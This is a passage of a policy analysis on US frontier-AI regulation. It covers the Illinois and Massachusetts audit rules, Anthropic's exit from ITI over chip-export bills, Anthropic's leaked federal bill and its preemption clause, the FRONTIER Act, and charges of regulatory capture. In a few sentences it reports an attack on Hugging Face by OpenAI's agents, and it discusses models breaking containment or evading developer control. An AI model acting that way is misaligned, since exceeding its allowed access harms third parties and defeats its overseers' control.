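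Illinois gave developers and the auditing profession almost 18 months to prepare between the governor's signature and the first audits, and its law sets requirements for auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. Waiting for the profession to mature before requiring audits also has a drawback, because few firms will train specialists for a service that nobody has to buy. The Massachusetts bill would try to increase supply along with demand by having the Attorney General set standards, explore licensing and help fund new evaluators.

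The largest developers have since weakened the objection that companies cannot hire auditors. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were among six companies that agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the Trump administration, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies presumably expect to find competent auditors, though a voluntary promise does not show that the auditors will be good.

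The objection is more convincing against the Massachusetts evaluations. Checking whether a company published a document on time is fairly simple, but two competent evaluators could disagree about whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. CCIA and SIIA wrote both letters before the Senate added the evaluations, so they were criticising the easier task.

### Cost and conflicting rules

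CCIA and SIIA also warned that startups could least afford the cost of audits. In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Fields predicted that AI development would move to states with clearer rules or none.

Most startups would not have to hire an auditor under SB 315, because the duty applies only above $500 million in annual revenue. The Massachusetts audit and evaluation requirements also apply only to large frontier developers. Fields' prediction is doubtful too. SB 315 covers OpenAI and Anthropic although both are based in San Francisco, so a developer would not escape the law by keeping its offices out of Illinois.

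For large developers, lost time may be a more serious problem than the expense. OpenAI warned that the Massachusetts reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers lawmakers feared. The amendment does not require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, but at least three evaluations a year would take time from safety staff who also prepare releases.

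The last objection was that states would impose conflicting rules. Fowler said that inconsistency among states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." The Massachusetts High Technology Council, a business association, told legislative leaders in a letter, *Competitiveness Priorities for An Act relative to economic development in the commonwealth* (Mahoney, 2026), that the state should not become a "regulatory outlier". The council also asked for alignment with federal and multistate standards and time to correct good-faith violations.

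The existing laws differ. California allows 15 days for most incident reports, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. New York's definition of a catastrophe starts at 100 deaths or serious injuries, compared with 50 in Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But a developer can handle such differences by following the stricter rule everywhere. The Massachusetts evaluations would add a duty without stopping a company from obeying Illinois law. The letters from CCIA, SIIA and the High Technology Council contain no example of two state rules that a developer could not obey at once.

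Some of the lawmakers behind these bills would also prefer a single national rule. Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, said that "the states shouldn't be doing this", but that Congress had left them no choice. *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) reported from an Axios event that Barry Finegold, who led the Massachusetts bill through the Senate, thought regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in.

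## Anthropic's departure from the Information Technology Industry Council

A dispute over chip exports led Anthropic to leave the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI). *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 8 September 2026, reported that the company was ending its membership because ITI was trying to block three bills that Anthropic supported. Anthropic's disputes with trade groups over AI safety bills are not known to have led it to leave any of them.

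The dispute concerned who may buy advanced chips and the machines that make them, not rules for AI models. None of the three bills would require Anthropic to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. The case is still useful for comparison because it is the only documented resignation among Anthropic's breaks with trade associations.

### What the three bills would do

The United States already restricts sales of AI chips to China, but mostly through regulations that an administration can relax without Congress. In December 2025, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Supporters of the bills wanted Congress to set more lasting limits.

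The AI OVERWATCH Act is the hardest of the three to summarise because lawmakers kept revising it. Curi described a version that would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and wait for a review period before approving exports of sensitive chips to adversary countries. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that backs the bill, likened this to the way Congress reviews foreign military sales. By December the bill had become more of a ban. Eastland reported for Bloomberg, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that it would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues had written three days earlier that the ban would be permanent, so they may have been describing a different draft. According to both accounts, the bill would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips,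 which they can otherwise rent in data centres outside China.

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking for advanced AI chips sent abroad, or monitoring of the buyer's inventory, so that a customer in a third country could not smuggle them to China.

The MATCH Act covers the equipment that China needs to make its own chips. Much of it comes from companies in allied countries, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. US officials would first negotiate with those allies, and the administration would then have to apply American controls to the foreign companies. According to the findings in a committee text from the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), the controls should keep Chinese makers of advanced chips from using American and allied technology.

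The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42–2 in January 2026 and the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports them. The committee also advanced the MATCH Act. In July the sponsors got all three bills into the manager's amendment, a package of changes to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), a news report reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. That gave the bills a much better chance of passing than separate votes would have.

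### ITI's objections

On 3 September ITI wrote to the Armed Services Committees of both chambers, asking them to strip the three bills from the defence legislation. It argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in global markets. It called the 18-month review period in the AI OVERWATCH Act "an eternity", although the sponsors had already cut it from two years. The complaint is reasonable from a seller's point of view, since Nvidia was selling a successor to Blackwell by the end of the year, but the bill's supporters would consider selling China only outdated chips a success.

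ITI had set out the market argument more fully in April, when its chief executive, Oxman (2026), told a House committee that China's technology was becoming more competitive abroad, especially in developing countries. On this view, if American products become harder to buy, customers will turn to Chinese suppliers, who will use the revenue to improve.

ITI's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published shortly before the March committee vote, applied the same reasoning to tracking. ITI accepted that companies might have good commercial reasons to verify where their chips are. But it argued that a government mandate would suggest that Washington controlled the technology, and would lead the countries that ought to be American companies' best customers to doubt its security and privacy.

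This argument is strongest against the Chip Security Act, which would affect buyers worldwide. It is weaker against the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would block sales to China and other adversaries, whose militaries may also benefit from the chips. ITI could answer that blocked sales would still bring revenue to Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival. How much that matters depends on how quickly Huawei could replace the missing chips, and the MATCH Act is meant to slow that replacement.

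A separate, technical objection to tracking is now weaker. Nvidia and other companies had said through an industry group that tracking was untested and might not be feasible, but on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use software that can track where its processors are. The announcement doesn't answer ITI's point about trust, because customers may mind a supplier's software less than a government's order.

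### How united ITI was

ITI's spokesperson attributed the departure to the members' broad consensus against the bills, and told Curi that this position had widespread support in the technology industry and in business generally. Curi's report quotes nobody from Anthropic.

The claim of broad agreement is plausible, since Nvidia stood to lose sales and other members rent out chips around the world. But the spokesperson did not say how many members supported or opposed the letter, and a company with no stake in chip exports might have gone along with it without caring much. Google's and OpenAI's membership alone does not show that they agreed with every objection.

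Anthropic's position was also awkward because it was supporting limits on the sales of one of its own investors. Reuters had described Nvidia and Amazon, both ITI members, as major backers of Anthropic. The company was also leaving an association that had spoken up for it in its dispute with the Pentagon six months earlier and later joined a court brief on the same subject.

### Leaving and dissenting compared

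Anthropic could have supported the bills without resigning. In its letter opposing another chip-export bill, the GAIN AI Act, ITI (2025) called itself "consensus-driven" and presented the letter as the collective opinion of its members rather than the position of any one company. A member could therefore have disagreed publicly and stayed. Anthropic had done roughly that as a member of TechNet in 2024, when it gave SB 1047 qualified approval and TechNet asked for a veto.

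The table sets the resignation beside the earlier cases in which Anthropic was, or may have been, a member of the association it contradicted.

| Case | Association's position | Anthropic's position | Was Anthropic a member? | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, 2024 | TechNet asked for a veto | Qualified approval | Yes, since June 2024 | None reported |
| Federal moratorium, 2025 | TechNet and ITI in favour | Against | Unconfirmed for both | None reported |
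| SB 53, 2025 | TechNet opposed unless amended | Endorsed | Unconfirmed | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | TechNet objected to the audits | Supported | Unconfirmed | None reported |
| Three chip bills, 2026 | ITI asked Congress to remove them | Supported | Yes, in ITI | Left ITI |

The date Anthropic joined ITI is not established, so its departure, shown in the last row, should not be used as evidence of how it weighed the association's positions. If Anthropic belonged to ITI in June 2025, it stayed despite the association's support for suspending state AI laws and then left over chips, which would suggest that it cared more about exports or had run out of patience. If it joined later, it had no membership to give up over the moratorium.

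The same gap exists for the GAIN AI Act. ITI's letter opposing that bill is dated 8 September 2025, exactly a year before the news of the resignation. Anthropic may have been a member throughout that year of lobbying against chip controls, or it may have joined partway through, when ITI's views were already public. In either case, the resignation would look less like a reaction to one letter.

The only firm comparison is therefore TechNet and SB 1047, but Anthropic was a new TechNet member at the time and had a lukewarm opinion of the bill. Two years later, it fully supported the chip bills.

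### Why Anthropic may have left ITI and not TechNet

The best-documented explanation is that export controls matter a great deal to Anthropic. On 12 September, four days after Curi's report, Dario Amodei published an essay warning of "grave danger" to America and other countries if China took the lead in AI. He asked the government to keep its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported that on 30 November he went further, proposing to block shipments of these chips and equipment to China and cut off Chinese customers' remote access to data centres.

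Amodei argued that stricter chip export controls would protect the American lead in AI, which would give companies room to develop their models more carefully. Trump has used the fear that China will catch up to argue for lighter rules. If export controls made that less likely, his argument would be weaker, and the chip bills would make domestic AI regulation easier to defend even though they don't regulate AI models.

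Export controls would also help Anthropic commercially, by holding back Chinese competitors and perhaps by leaving more chips for American buyers. State audits, by contrast, cost the company money. There is no direct evidence that commercial interest decided the matter, but commercial interest and the safety argument both favor export controls, so Amodei's statements cannot show which counted for more. His statements also don't show that he ranked export controls above AI safety laws, which he has called urgent too.

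Curi attributes the resignation to ITI's direct lobbying, and there is evidence for this. ITI asked Congress to remove three bills by name, so Anthropic's dues were helping to pay for a campaign against specific measures it wanted. This could explain why Anthropic reacted differently to the moratorium, on which ITI's published statement was mainly about infrastructure money and a national framework. It cannot explain why Anthropic stayed in TechNet in 2024, since TechNet had also asked Newsom to veto a specific bill.

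Another possibility is that Anthropic saw no chance of changing ITI's position. ITI represents chip companies, and it had been fighting export bills for at least a year. AI developers' opinions on safety laws have shifted more. OpenAI, for example, testified in favour of the Illinois audits that TechNet criticised, so a dissenter in TechNet could hope that others would join it. This explanation fits the facts, but nobody at Anthropic has publicly given it as a reason.

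Anthropic was also much larger in 2026 than when it joined TechNet. A large company can hire more lobbyists of its own, so it would lose less by resigning from an association. No evidence was found that this influenced the decision.

The timing probably mattered as well. The Senate was due back from its summer recess on 14 September, with the defence bill awaiting debate. The resignation became public six days earlier and showed senators that at least one leading AI developer rejected ITI's letter. Whether Anthropic planned the timing is unconfirmed.

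### What happened to the bills

The outlook in September was uncertain. The House had passed its defence bill in July, but the Senate had failed to open debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Semafor had reported in late August that the White House opposed the three chip bills, while Curi reported that the bills had entered the Senate package after technical assistance from the White House. The two reports are compatible because officials often help word bills they oppose.

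The GAIN AI Act was also a discouraging precedent. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, to remove it from that year's defence bill, and Congress left it out.

Lau and colleagues wrote that the push for export controls gained momentum in November. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the final defence bill.

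On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include all three bills in the final text. Eastland, citing unnamed people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the bills had changed very little. Equipment makers won one concession in the MATCH Act. It would now let them service restricted machines in China with US permission, instead of banning the work outright. As of 4 December, Congress had neither published the final defence bill nor voted on it.

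ITI therefore appears not to have got what it asked for in September. Anthropic deserves little of the credit, because the bills were in the Senate package two months before it resigned, and neither Eastland nor Lau and colleagues mention the company in explaining the bills' progress. It is unconfirmed whether any other member left ITI over the bills.

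## Anthropic's own draft federal bill and its preemption clause

On 16 October 2026, just over five weeks after news broke that Anthropic had resigned from ITI, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. The draft would set national rules for frontier developers but override state laws of the kind Anthropic had supported since 2025. Safety advocates, who had often sided with the company, attacked the draft over the weekend.

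Anthropic confirmed the draft was genuine. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies" but would not say how widely the company had pitched it, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, a June policy paper.

### The Advanced AI Framework

In the framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed rules for companies that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules would cover only companies that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These companies would test their models for four kinds of catastrophic risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish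 a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of it.

Anthropic recognised that developers might pick the most lenient evaluator. It suggested that the government set standards for evaluators, explore licensing them, and rate them on their rigour. In high-stakes cases, the government could assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random.

The framework lists options for blocking dangerous models instead of recommending one system. A government agency could act if a developer had not published its reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, stop it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, Congress could require the agency to go to court first.

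Under the framework, Congress should override state law only if the federal regime "meets or exceeds the strongest measures proposed in this framework." Even then, states should lose only the specific functions Congress had taken over, such as testing for catastrophic risks, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in the states' favour.

### What the draft would do

Much of the draft resembles California's SB 53. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill*, developers would have to write safety frameworks, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents to the US Commerce Department instead of a state agency.

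The draft adds periodic outside evaluations of each developer and its models. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reported that an evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours after completing its assessment to tell the department.

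To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in the District of Columbia that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The judge could then suspend the model's release or use, including use inside the company. No other federal department, agency or official could suspend a model.

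The preemption clause covers state and local rules on public disclosure of risks, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the clause does not affect child-safety and civil-rights laws. Anthropic has said the clause also does not affect whistleblower laws or the common law on liability, under which people can sue for harm.

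The clause would leave little of California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act apart from California's whistleblower rules, because both laws consist mostly of disclosure and incident reporting requirements. It would also displace the audit requirements in Illinois and the evaluation requirements pending in Massachusetts, both of which Anthropic had supported.

### The objections and Anthropic's answers

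Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied to the critics on 18 October. He wrote that congressional offices had wanted to see the framework as a bill, and that the draft left out some of what Anthropic hoped would become law. The AI policy blogger thezvi quoted much of his reply and responded to it.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected most strongly to a provision that seemed intended to stop states from suspending a model by statute or court order. He thought this would leave the public less protected than under existing law. State courts can already order a company to stop doing something dangerous. In a current example mentioned by thezvi, eight states suing OpenAI wanted a court to halt the company's tests of advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. If Calvin read the provision correctly, it could prevent such an order.

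Cimino answered that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and should come with a national policy stronger than the state laws it replaced. He compared it to federal rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. But in both fields a federal regulator must approve a reactor or device before anyone uses it, while Anthropic's draft would let developers release models without approval. He conceded that the wording needed work, and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

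Calvin also thought the government would rarely be able to meet the standard for suspending a model. It would have to show in detail that nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give the government's conclusion no deference. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be instructed to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

One argument for a strict standard is that a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse emergency powers, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, pointed out. Anthropic had reason to worry about this because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but that the bar should not be so high that nobody ever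 used it.

He compared the procedure to emergency action on workplace safety. thezvi replied that workplace dangers are limited, but a mistake with a frontier model might be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop the model first and argue in court later. The framework had suggested a compromise for imminent risks, in which an agency's order would take effect at once but lapse unless a court upheld it. The leaked procedure does not appear to include that option.

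Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could not regulate a model that threatened to kill only a few people, and that the bill's list of risks left out harms such as fraud. The magazine overstated the first point. The bill's threshold for harm limits the government's power to block a model, but the developer would still have to publish its safety framework and have its models evaluated.

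Cimino replied that the numbers came from California law but it was probably time to reconsider them. That law, SB 53, is a weaker precedent than this reply suggests, because it uses the numbers to decide which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft would use them to limit when a court could stop a model. SB 53 also covers "material" risks, which need not be imminent.

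The draft sets no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Bullock expected them to compete by offering developers the least bothersome checks at the lowest price. But he credited the draft with giving evaluators continuing appointments and better access to information than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would. Cimino said Anthropic was working on requirements for evaluators and on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping". The framework had already listed several ways to prevent it in June, so lack of time is unlikely to explain why the draft omits them.

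Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, asked how Anthropic could still think its June proposals were sufficient after a summer that included an attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI platform Hugging Face. Cimino pointed to two additions, which would let a court halt a model's internal use and require developers to report a model that broke containment and gained access to outside systems. The reporting requirement would probably have covered the Hugging Face attack, though thezvi cited the attack as an example of what the draft's thresholds would miss. Cimino said Anthropic would also explore stricter incident reporting and ways for the government to slow frontier development across the industry.

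Some critics wanted a stricter bill, but David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said the lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm startups, according to the Russian technology site iXBT. If the draft keeps the financial thresholds in Anthropic's framework, few startups would meet them, although one with enough funding to spend $1 billion a year on research would.

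Anthropic had not presented a final version by 22 October, according to iXBT. On 5 November, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Baker Botts, still described the bill as an early, private draft. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has since shared a revised text with Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

Several critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a bipartisan House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft they released on 4 June, which would have preempted state laws on AI model development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that ITI and the Business Software Alliance supported the discussion draft, while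 the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, was among those that objected to its preemption.

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills and introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The government could also halt the deployment of dangerous models. Bullock considered the bill significantly stronger than Anthropic's in two respects: its emergency shutdown power and the authority it gives regulators to write new rules.

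As introduced, Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Exceptions preserve laws that apply to everyone, rules for companies and people who use AI, protections for minors, and conditions states set for their own purchases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

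HB 286, a Utah bill that failed in 2026, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. Section 9(b) would block both requirements if Utah tried again. But Utah could probably still require the bill's child protection plans for popular chatbots under the exception for minors.

Section 9(b) covers the same three areas that Anthropic's draft would take from the states. The critics therefore complained mainly that Anthropic offered less federal regulation in return and apparently added a bar on state orders suspending a model.

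### The change to floor preemption

On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would replace the bar with floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. For example, if the federal deadline for incident reports were 15 days, Illinois could keep its 72-hour deadline, but a state with a 30-day deadline could not keep it.

Other comparisons would be harder. A state might require a yearly audit that covered more risks than a federal audit held every six months. Without a clear test in the bill, a court would probably have to decide which was more protective.

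A floor also gives companies much less in return for federal regulation. A developer would have to obey the federal law and any stricter state law, so the fragmented rules that CCIA complains about would remain. Broadband Breakfast asked whether CCIA would accept a floor, but no answer is known. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the original bill in July.

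TechNet's position on either version is unconfirmed. ITI supported the June discussion draft, which included a three-year preemption, but its position on the FRONTIER Act is unconfirmed. Anthropic's position is also unconfirmed, although thezvi understood Cimino to be presenting the company's draft as a stronger version of the bill.

Trahan released her outline after Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in the midterms. She may advance the bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. The revised version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

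As of 29 November, Trahan had not released the full revised text. In September, the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. It is unconfirmed whether the hearing took place. The bill's sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January.

The Senate has a competing proposal from Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune. Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that her sources considered it the only AI safety bill with a chance before 2027.

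### Whether Anthropic moved towards the associations

The positions on preemption differ in what the federal government would have to do and what the states would lose.

| Position | Federal rules | State laws displaced |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June 2025 | Developers disclose their tests and safety measures | State disclosure rules, once a federal standard exists |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | At least as strong as the framework's strongest measures | Only those on functions Congress takes over |
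| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Disclosure, evaluations, incident reports, suspension by a court | Rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting; apparently also orders suspending a model |
| CCIA | A single national standard, not overly restrictive | State AI laws; exact scope unconfirmed |
| TechNet | None required under the 2025 moratorium; 2026 requests unconfirmed | Most state AI regulation, for five or ten years under the moratorium |
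| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Disclosure, risk plans, audits, incident reports, power to halt models | New obligations in three areas |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 outline | Similar, with additions on incidents and self-improvement | Only laws less protective than the federal one |

The draft can be read as a move by Anthropic towards the associations' position. Anthropic had supported state audit laws that CCIA and TechNet criticised, and now proposed to override those laws. Cimino also described a concession to members of Congress who share the associations' main demand. He wrote that these members were reluctant to pass any law that did not constrain regulation, and that Anthropic had to address their concerns.

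Anthropic had already accepted preemption in 2025, provided that a federal standard came with it. The October draft puts both in the same law. Its federal duties go well beyond the disclosure Amodei asked for in 2025. They include outside evaluations, although CCIA had argued in July that auditors were not ready for compulsory audits. The associations would get more uniform rules, but much stricter ones than they wanted. Unlike the moratorium, the draft would also leave in force most state AI laws that don't concern frontier safety.

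The other reading is that Anthropic kept its condition of a strong federal law. That is true by the standard Amodei set in 2025, but not by Anthropic's own framework. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes a statement in which Bores argued that the draft was weaker than the framework, and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not have preempted anything.

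Anthropic could reply that the framework only listed options for blocking models and allowed lawmakers to start with a lighter approach. That would justify a modest federal bill, but not one that also overrode the states, because the framework made preemption depend on its strongest measures. Cimino's explanation that the draft left some ideas out doesn't justify preemption either. An incomplete bill can be a useful first step if states remain free to fill the gaps.

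Anthropic still wanted federal rules in place before states lost their powers, but it would accept weaker rules than it had demanded four months earlier. This moved it closer to the trade associations on what preemption should require in exchange, though the two sides remained far apart on how strictly to regulate developers. It is unclear from the draft alone whether Anthropic made the concession to win votes, to protect its business or to limit the power of an administration it distrusted.

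Anthropic's response to Trahan's federal floor would be a better test of what the company wants. If it accepts preemption only to get strong federal rules, it should welcome a bill that provides those rules without preemption, but if it mainly wants a single set of rules, it would have reason to resist the bill.

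## The charge of regulatory capture and the campaign money

Since June 2025, critics in the press, the Trump administration and Congress have argued that Anthropic wants AI laws because they would hold back its competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to its own advantage, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Safety advocates later attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill for regulating developers too lightly.

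### Sacks's accusation and Amodei's reply

On 14 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem," as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

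According to Lee's *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025), Sacks was replying on X to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. Clark found the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* also quotes him saying Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas. The technology investor Reid Hoffman publicly sided with Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (2025).

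Dario Amodei replied on 21 October with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He wrote that Anthropic had disagreed with one provision of Trump's budget bill, the moratorium, and that it supported SB 53 only because Congress was too slow. He noted that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption to protect startups. He added that tens of thousands of startups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us."

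Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, because smaller frontier developers still have some duties under SB 53. But he had a good answer to the claim about a "regulatory frenzy". He named only one bill that Anthropic had supported, out of the more than 1,100 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Sacks could respond that Anthropic helped keep all those bills alive by opposing the moratorium, but the company probably had little effect on that vote.

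The capture charge is harder to assess because it combines the claim that Anthropic doesn't believe its own warnings with the claim that it would profit from the laws it supports. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) took the first claim, that talk of AI safety was "a mere commercial tactic", to be the core of the attack, and called it a convenient line for people who want faster AI development. A company can be sincere and still profit, and outsiders can test the claim about profit much more easily than the claim about sincerity.

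### The economic argument

In June 2025, the libertarian magazine Reason responded to Amodei's essay against the moratorium by arguing that the public should distrust established companies that ask for regulation, because the rules may keep out new competitors and protect existing profits. It compared Amodei with Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had asked lawmakers for AI oversight in 2023.

*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that some members of Congress had similar suspicions by 2026. James Andrew Lewis, a researcher and former US diplomat, told Earle, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

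The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Laws on frontier AI raise the costs of Anthropic's rivals.
2. Anthropic can bear such costs more easily than its rivals can.
3. Anthropic therefore gains from the laws.

If the conclusion is true, it would be a good reason to discount Anthropic's advice, though it would not prove that this was why the company supported the laws.

The two experts Reason quoted were more worried about state laws than about capture. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute thought 50 state transparency laws would be burdensome, but called national transparency regulation "absolutely the way to go." Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency to include audits and even criminal penalties. Amodei's essay had supported only narrow disclosure rules, but Chilson's point became more relevant to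 Anthropic in 2026, when the company supported audits in Illinois and outside evaluations in Massachusetts.

### Which rivals would pay

The laws Anthropic has supported impose few direct costs on startups, because the main duties fall only on large frontier developers. A startup that builds an app on someone else's model would pay only if the developer passed on its costs, which for Anthropic would mean raising prices for its own customers.

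Amodei's point about customers is less convincing for startups that train their own models, because Anthropic could want these competitors to fail even if it wants companies that build on Claude to thrive. The most plausible victim of capture is therefore a new, well-funded developer of frontier models. SB 53 would impose lighter requirements on it until its revenue grew. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would apply to it sooner, because it also covers companies with very large AI research budgets. Such a company could afford an outside evaluator, but the work might distract a small staff.

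Anthropic's record on thresholds is mixed. Its 2024 request on SB 1047's threshold could only have reduced the number of regulated companies, but the $100 million revenue threshold it suggested in 2025 would have protected fewer small developers than the one California chose. The trade associations wanted California to stop using company size at all, a position Anthropic would have had reason to support if it had mainly wanted to burden small rivals.

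### Whether Anthropic can bear the costs more easily

Anthropic could pay for compliance more easily than a small developer. It had revenue of $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari* (2026). At that rate, it takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, about every twelve minutes. It also had about $131 billion on hand, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

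The charge of regulatory capture depends on the rules imposing costs on rivals that would struggle to pay them. Small developers would struggle, but they are largely exempt. The largest developers must follow the full rules and can afford to; one of them, Google, is richer than Anthropic. The argument is strongest for a company just above the threshold, and there are probably few of those.

Anthropic could still gain in another way, because SB 53 mostly required what the leading developers already did. A company that already publishes its safety framework has little extra work to do when the law requires one, while a large competitor that has never written one must create it from scratch. Anthropic openly gave a version of this argument as a reason for endorsing the bill.

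This seems to be the most accurate version of the capture charge, but whether it is a criticism depends on the value of the disclosures. If they help the public judge real dangers, the law removes an unfair advantage from companies that withhold them, but if they are mostly paperwork, Anthropic has persuaded the state to impose Anthropic's own practices on other companies.

The same argument fits the 2026 bills less well. The outside evaluations in Massachusetts would create new work for Anthropic as well as its competitors. Anthropic also wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models, which would be most likely to affect companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic. However, its October draft would reduce the burden on Anthropic by making that power hard to use and letting evaluators certify themselves.

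### What Anthropic has told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic released its S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. In it, Anthropic wrote that the rules it advocates could increase its compliance burdens, limit its products and "slow our growth relative to competitors." It also wrote that regulators had used its published safety information as grounds to scrutinise it more closely than less transparent companies. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the filing at length.

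The statements are weak evidence against the idea that regulation is simply good for Anthropic's business. A company can be liable for misleading investors, but companies list almost every imaginable risk in such filings, and Anthropic did not estimate the costs. The scrutiny Anthropic complains about also gives it a commercial reason to support transparency laws, since it would no longer stand out if every large developer had to disclose the same information.

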